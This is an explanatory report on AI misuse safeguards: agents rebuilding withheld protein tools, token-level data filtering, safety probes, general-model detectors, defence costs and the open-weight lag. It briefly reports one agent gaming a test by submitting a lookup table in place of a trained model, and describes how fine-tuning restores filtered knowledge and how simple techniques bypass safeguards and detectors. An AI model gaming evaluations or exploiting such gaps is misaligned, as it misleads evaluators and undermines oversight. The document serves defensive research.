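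ProteinMPNN was a harder test. Claude Opus 5 matched the original from the abstract alone, averaging 101 per cent. The original training code reached 89 per cent when run under the same limits. However, ProteinMPNN's code is public, and the agents may have remembered parts of it. An automated check found possible signs of recall in 17 of 24 attempts, compared with three of 24 for the molecule tool.

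With RFdiffusion3, one agent scored well only by submitting a lookup table of known protein structures instead of a trained model. The original training code also failed when limited to 12 hours, so the agents may have lacked computing time rather than skill. A tool's complexity may protect it for now, but we can't tell from this test how much.

The agents also didn't have to find any data. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code alone doesn't control a tool's capabilities, and they see a case for exploring controls on data. A hosted coding agent can refuse to help, as Claude Fable 5 did when the team tried to include it. But Kimi K3, an open-weight model, averaged 92 per cent on ProteinMPNN with the full paper.

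## Which defence copes better as models grow

Researchers have tested most removal methods on models far smaller than today's leading ones. A method is of little use if it works only on small models or if its cost grows faster than the developer's budget. Developers also have to plan for more users and for new kinds of misuse as models become more capable.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

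The most detailed evidence on how well filtering works as models grow comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which Neil Rathi and Alec Radford published early in 2026. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small have no significant dangerous abilities, so the researchers instead tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related subjects such as biology.

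The filters described so far drop whole documents. Suppose a 1,000-token history of computing includes a 40-token snippet of COBOL. A document filter must either keep the snippet or drop the other 960 tokens with it. Rathi and Radford's classifier labels each token separately, so the model can still learn from the other 960.

The researchers tested two ways of filtering out medical tokens during training. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a special marker, so the model never reads the original. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something from the medical tokens.

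Researchers compared filtering tokens with filtering documents by training models of 521 million parameters with filters of varying strictness, which removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

For each model size, Rathi and Radford calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered one at predicting medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both filters had a larger effect on larger models.

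The largest token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost little in other subjects. Their answers to common health questions were about ten times less likely to be correct, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

An attacker could restore the missing ability with less than 7,000 times as much computing, because they would start with a model that already handles language well and could train it on medicine alone. The 7,000 figure measures how much medicine the model failed to learn from its training text. Rathi and Radford tested this attack by fine-tuning their models on medical papers until the models matched the unfiltered one. At the largest size, the attack needed 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking and 13 times as many after token removal.

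Document filtering has only a small lead over RMU here. Shilov and colleagues found a more than sixfold lead in their biology experiment, so the advantage seems to depend a good deal on the subject and the details of the attack.

As the models grew, the attack took less compute relative to pretraining, whichever method the developer had used. This ratio fell fastest for RMU, so filtering's lead widened. The total compute needed for an attack can still rise while the ratio falls. If pretraining takes 100 times as much compute and the ratio drops to a tenth of its former value, the attack takes ten times as much compute. In the filtered protein models described earlier, the compute needed to recover the capability did rise with model size.

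Token removal also made it easier to teach the model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### When the labels are wrong

Even Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11 per cent of tokens. When they flipped more labels at random, filtering quickly became less effective, and the first few additional errors did the most damage.

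A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing everything that looks even slightly suspicious from the training data. This discards a lot of harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. The stricter filters also made the models somewhat worse at everything, and Rathi and Radford tested this approach only on models of up to 521 million parameters.

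Coarse labels were less of a problem than random errors. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at filtering tokens than one trained on token labels. When a small classifier labelled examples for a larger one, the larger one became better than the small one at classifying tokens, but not at classifying documents.

The original labels still have to come from a person or model that understands the subject. Rathi and Radford used labelling models far more capable than the ones they were training, which the developer of the world's most capable model can't do. Rathi and Radford don't establish how capable the labelling model needs to be.

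### Can a larger model work out what is missing?

A very capable model might learn a forbidden subject from the few passages a filter misses, or infer it from harmless text. For example, a model that had never seen a COBOL manual might reconstruct much of the language from error messages, job advertisements and articles about converting old programs to Java. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering might therefore become more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it.

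Casper and colleagues treat this as an open problem. They cite research in which language models inferred general knowledge from scattered pieces of information in their training text. They also say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

Larger models are also trained on more text, so more unwanted text gets past the filter. Suppose COBOL makes up 0.1 per cent of the training text and the filter misses 2 per cent of the COBOL. With 550 billion tokens of training text, as in *Deep Ignorance*, the filter would miss 11 million tokens of COBOL. With 100 times as much text, the same filter would miss 1.1 billion.

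So far there is little evidence that filtering fails as models grow. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, larger models were trained on proportionally more text. The largest was trained on about 30 times as much as the smallest, so roughly 30 times as much medical text must have slipped through the filter. The filter still had a greater effect on the largest model. The trend could reverse at sizes they didn't test. The filtered language models in the published comparisons have at most about seven billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford call for experiments on larger ones.

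If the reversal happens, they expect filtering to remain useful alongside detection. A model that has to work out a subject filtered from its training data must reason about it at length, which gives a classifier more text in which to spot the misuse.

### Probes improve with the model they read

A probe uses the activations of the model it guards, so it can benefit when that model improves. Wu and Wei (2026) measured this benefit in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* on 20 models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained two kinds of probe, a simple one that reads the last token at one layer and the all-layer kind that Anthropic uses in its classifiers. They trained each probe on between 32 and a million labelled examples.

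The examples came in pairs that differed only in the words that decided the label, so a probe couldn't do well just by reacting to the general subject. In one pair, the user asks about printing fake twenty-pound notes in one example and stage money in the other. The six tasks ranged from recognising false statements to spotting harmful requests inside jailbreaks.

Wu and Wei defined a probe's error as 1 − AUC, so a perfect probe has an error of 0. With a million labels, the error fell steadily with model size:

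E(N) = A·N^(−α)

Here N is the model's size in billions of parameters. When Qwen2.5 models were tested on recognising false statements, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so each doubling of the model's size cut the error by about 14 per cent. In the other families, a doubling cut it by 7 to 24 per cent.

With fewer labels, the error is higher:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

D is the number of labels, 0.5 is the error from random guessing, and B was 3,400 for the same family and task. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.32 for a seven-billion-parameter model and 0.19 for a 70-billion-parameter one. This matters when a new threat appears, because the developer will have few examples at first. The simple probe can also be the better choice at that stage. On a 32-billion-parameter model, it beat the all-layer probe until there were about 9,000 labels.

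When Wu and Wei fitted the formulas to the smaller models in a family, they predicted the error for the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72 per cent of cases. A safety team can therefore estimate how good a probe will be before collecting the labels.

These results don't show that probes on larger models are harder to fool. The jailbreak examples used published templates, and nobody tried to design attacks against the probes. The AUC also averages over all possible thresholds, while a real service needs one that produces very few false alarms.

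### A guard needs general ability too

A separate classifier doesn't improve just because the main model does. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a study by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, suggests that a good classifier needs much of a general model's understanding. In early 2025, the team tested specialised detectors on BELLS, a set of 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. For comparison, it simply asked general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 whether each prompt was harmful or benign.

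The general models did better overall than the specialised detectors. Some of the specialised detectors had learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak but not harmful content. They flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it was written like a jailbreak, but often passed a plain question about making a bomb. Two of them caught none of the plainly worded harmful prompts in some of the most dangerous categories. The best specialised detector was built on a general model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

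Models sometimes helped with requests they recognised as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful didn't match its behaviour on about 30 per cent of prompts, and for Mistral Large the figure was over 50 per cent. A second call to the same model to check for harm might therefore stop some requests that the first call would answer.

The tests are old, and the team couldn't include Anthropic's classifiers, which are also built from general models. A commenter objected that the harmless prompts were too obviously harmless to reveal whether general models block too much. Another commenter reported that in separate research, general models also beat specialised guards of about the same size, so the general models' advantage is probably not due only to size.

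Using the main model to monitor itself roughly doubles the computing needed. The CeSIA researchers suggested that using a smaller model from the same company as the monitor might add only about 10 per cent, though they hadn't tested this. If the next main model needs ten times as much computing and the monitor stays the same, the monitor adds only 1 per cent. But the gap in ability between the main model and the monitor has then widened, and attackers can exploit it. Keeping the gap constant would probably require more computing for the monitor each time the main model grows.

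Probes largely avoid this trade-off, and a two-stage cascade makes a stronger guard more affordable.

Filtering has a milder version of the same problem. Its classifier may also be worse at interpreting text than the model it helps to train, but people who write training documents seldom try to disguise their subject. The developer can also take weeks to check doubtful documents, while a guard has to decide before the user reads the answer.

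### What each defence costs as use grows

The developer filters the training data once per training run. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and running a classifier with n parameters over the same text takes about 2nD. Filtering therefore increases the compute needed for training by a fraction n/3N. A classifier with 224 million parameters, the size of Rathi and Radford's, would add about 4 per cent for a model with 1.8 billion parameters but only 0.04 per cent for one with 180 billion.

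To compare filtering with detection, suppose that a training run costs $100 million and answering users' queries costs $500 million a year. Filtering adds 1 per cent to the training cost, and monitoring adds 1 per cent to the cost of answering queries. Under either defence, expert work to define each threat and collect examples costs $0.5 million, and one filter or monitor can cover several threats with no extra computing cost. The table shows what the developer would spend by the end of the first year.

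| Situation | Filtering ($ million) | Detection ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| One threat, known before training | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| The same threat, with ten times as much use | 1.5 | 50.5 |
| Two threats, both known before training | 2 | 6 |
| Two threats, one discovered after release | 103 | 6 |

Filtering is cheaper when the developer knows the threats in advance, and its cost advantage grows as the model is used more. But filtering out a threat discovered after release requires a second training run. The developer would probably rely on a classifier until the next planned run, when adding the new subject to the filter would cost only the $0.5 million for experts.

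Detection is this cheap only if monitoring is efficient. At the 23.7 per cent overhead of Anthropic's first practical classifiers, monitoring would cost $118.5 million a year in computing, more than repeating the training run. Having the main model check every exchange would cost about $500 million a year.

The table leaves out the burden on honest users, which grows with the number of threats under both defences. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* dropped 8.4 per cent of documents to remove one subject. Ten such filters, if they each dropped different documents, would leave 16 per cent of the documents. Filtering tokens instead would remove much less harmless text. With detection, ten classifiers that each wrongly blocked 0.05 per cent of harmless exchanges could together block up to 0.5 per cent.

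More use also brings more attackers, so more of them get past a detector whose miss rate stays the same. If the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, having more people ask for it doesn't make the model more helpful.

### How long a hosted safeguard protects

Safeguards on a hosted model matter much less once attackers can download an equally capable model without them. Researchers estimate how long this takes by finding when a hosted model first matched the best open-weight model's score.

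Four studies measured how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models. Two of them covered general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used an index compiled by Epoch AI, the authors' research organisation, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index. The other two covered cyber attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index.

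| Ability | Date of estimate | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | October 2025 | 3 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| General | May 2026 | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| General | December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Cyber | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

These figures support the common claim that the lag is shrinking, but only for cyber attacks and only up to mid-2026. In December, AISI judged in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the cyber gap had "broadly held" since July. For general ability, Raschka's figures for individual models show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

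A lag of a few months can still be useful. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used one to help defenders. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyber exploits without human help, and gave access only to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had a similar ability. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated tests, but failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but AISI had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

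The lag limits removal from hosted models as much as it limits detection. If Anthropic had deleted the hacking skill from Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could still have acquired it, and defenders would have lost their head start. Filtering could extend the protected period if the developers of open-weight models did it, but every developer with a sufficiently capable model would have to take part. This would be harder to arrange for cyber skills, which are also useful for defence, than for the most dangerous parts of biology. The length of the lag in biology is also unclear, because AISI warns that its cyber results don't apply to other abilities.
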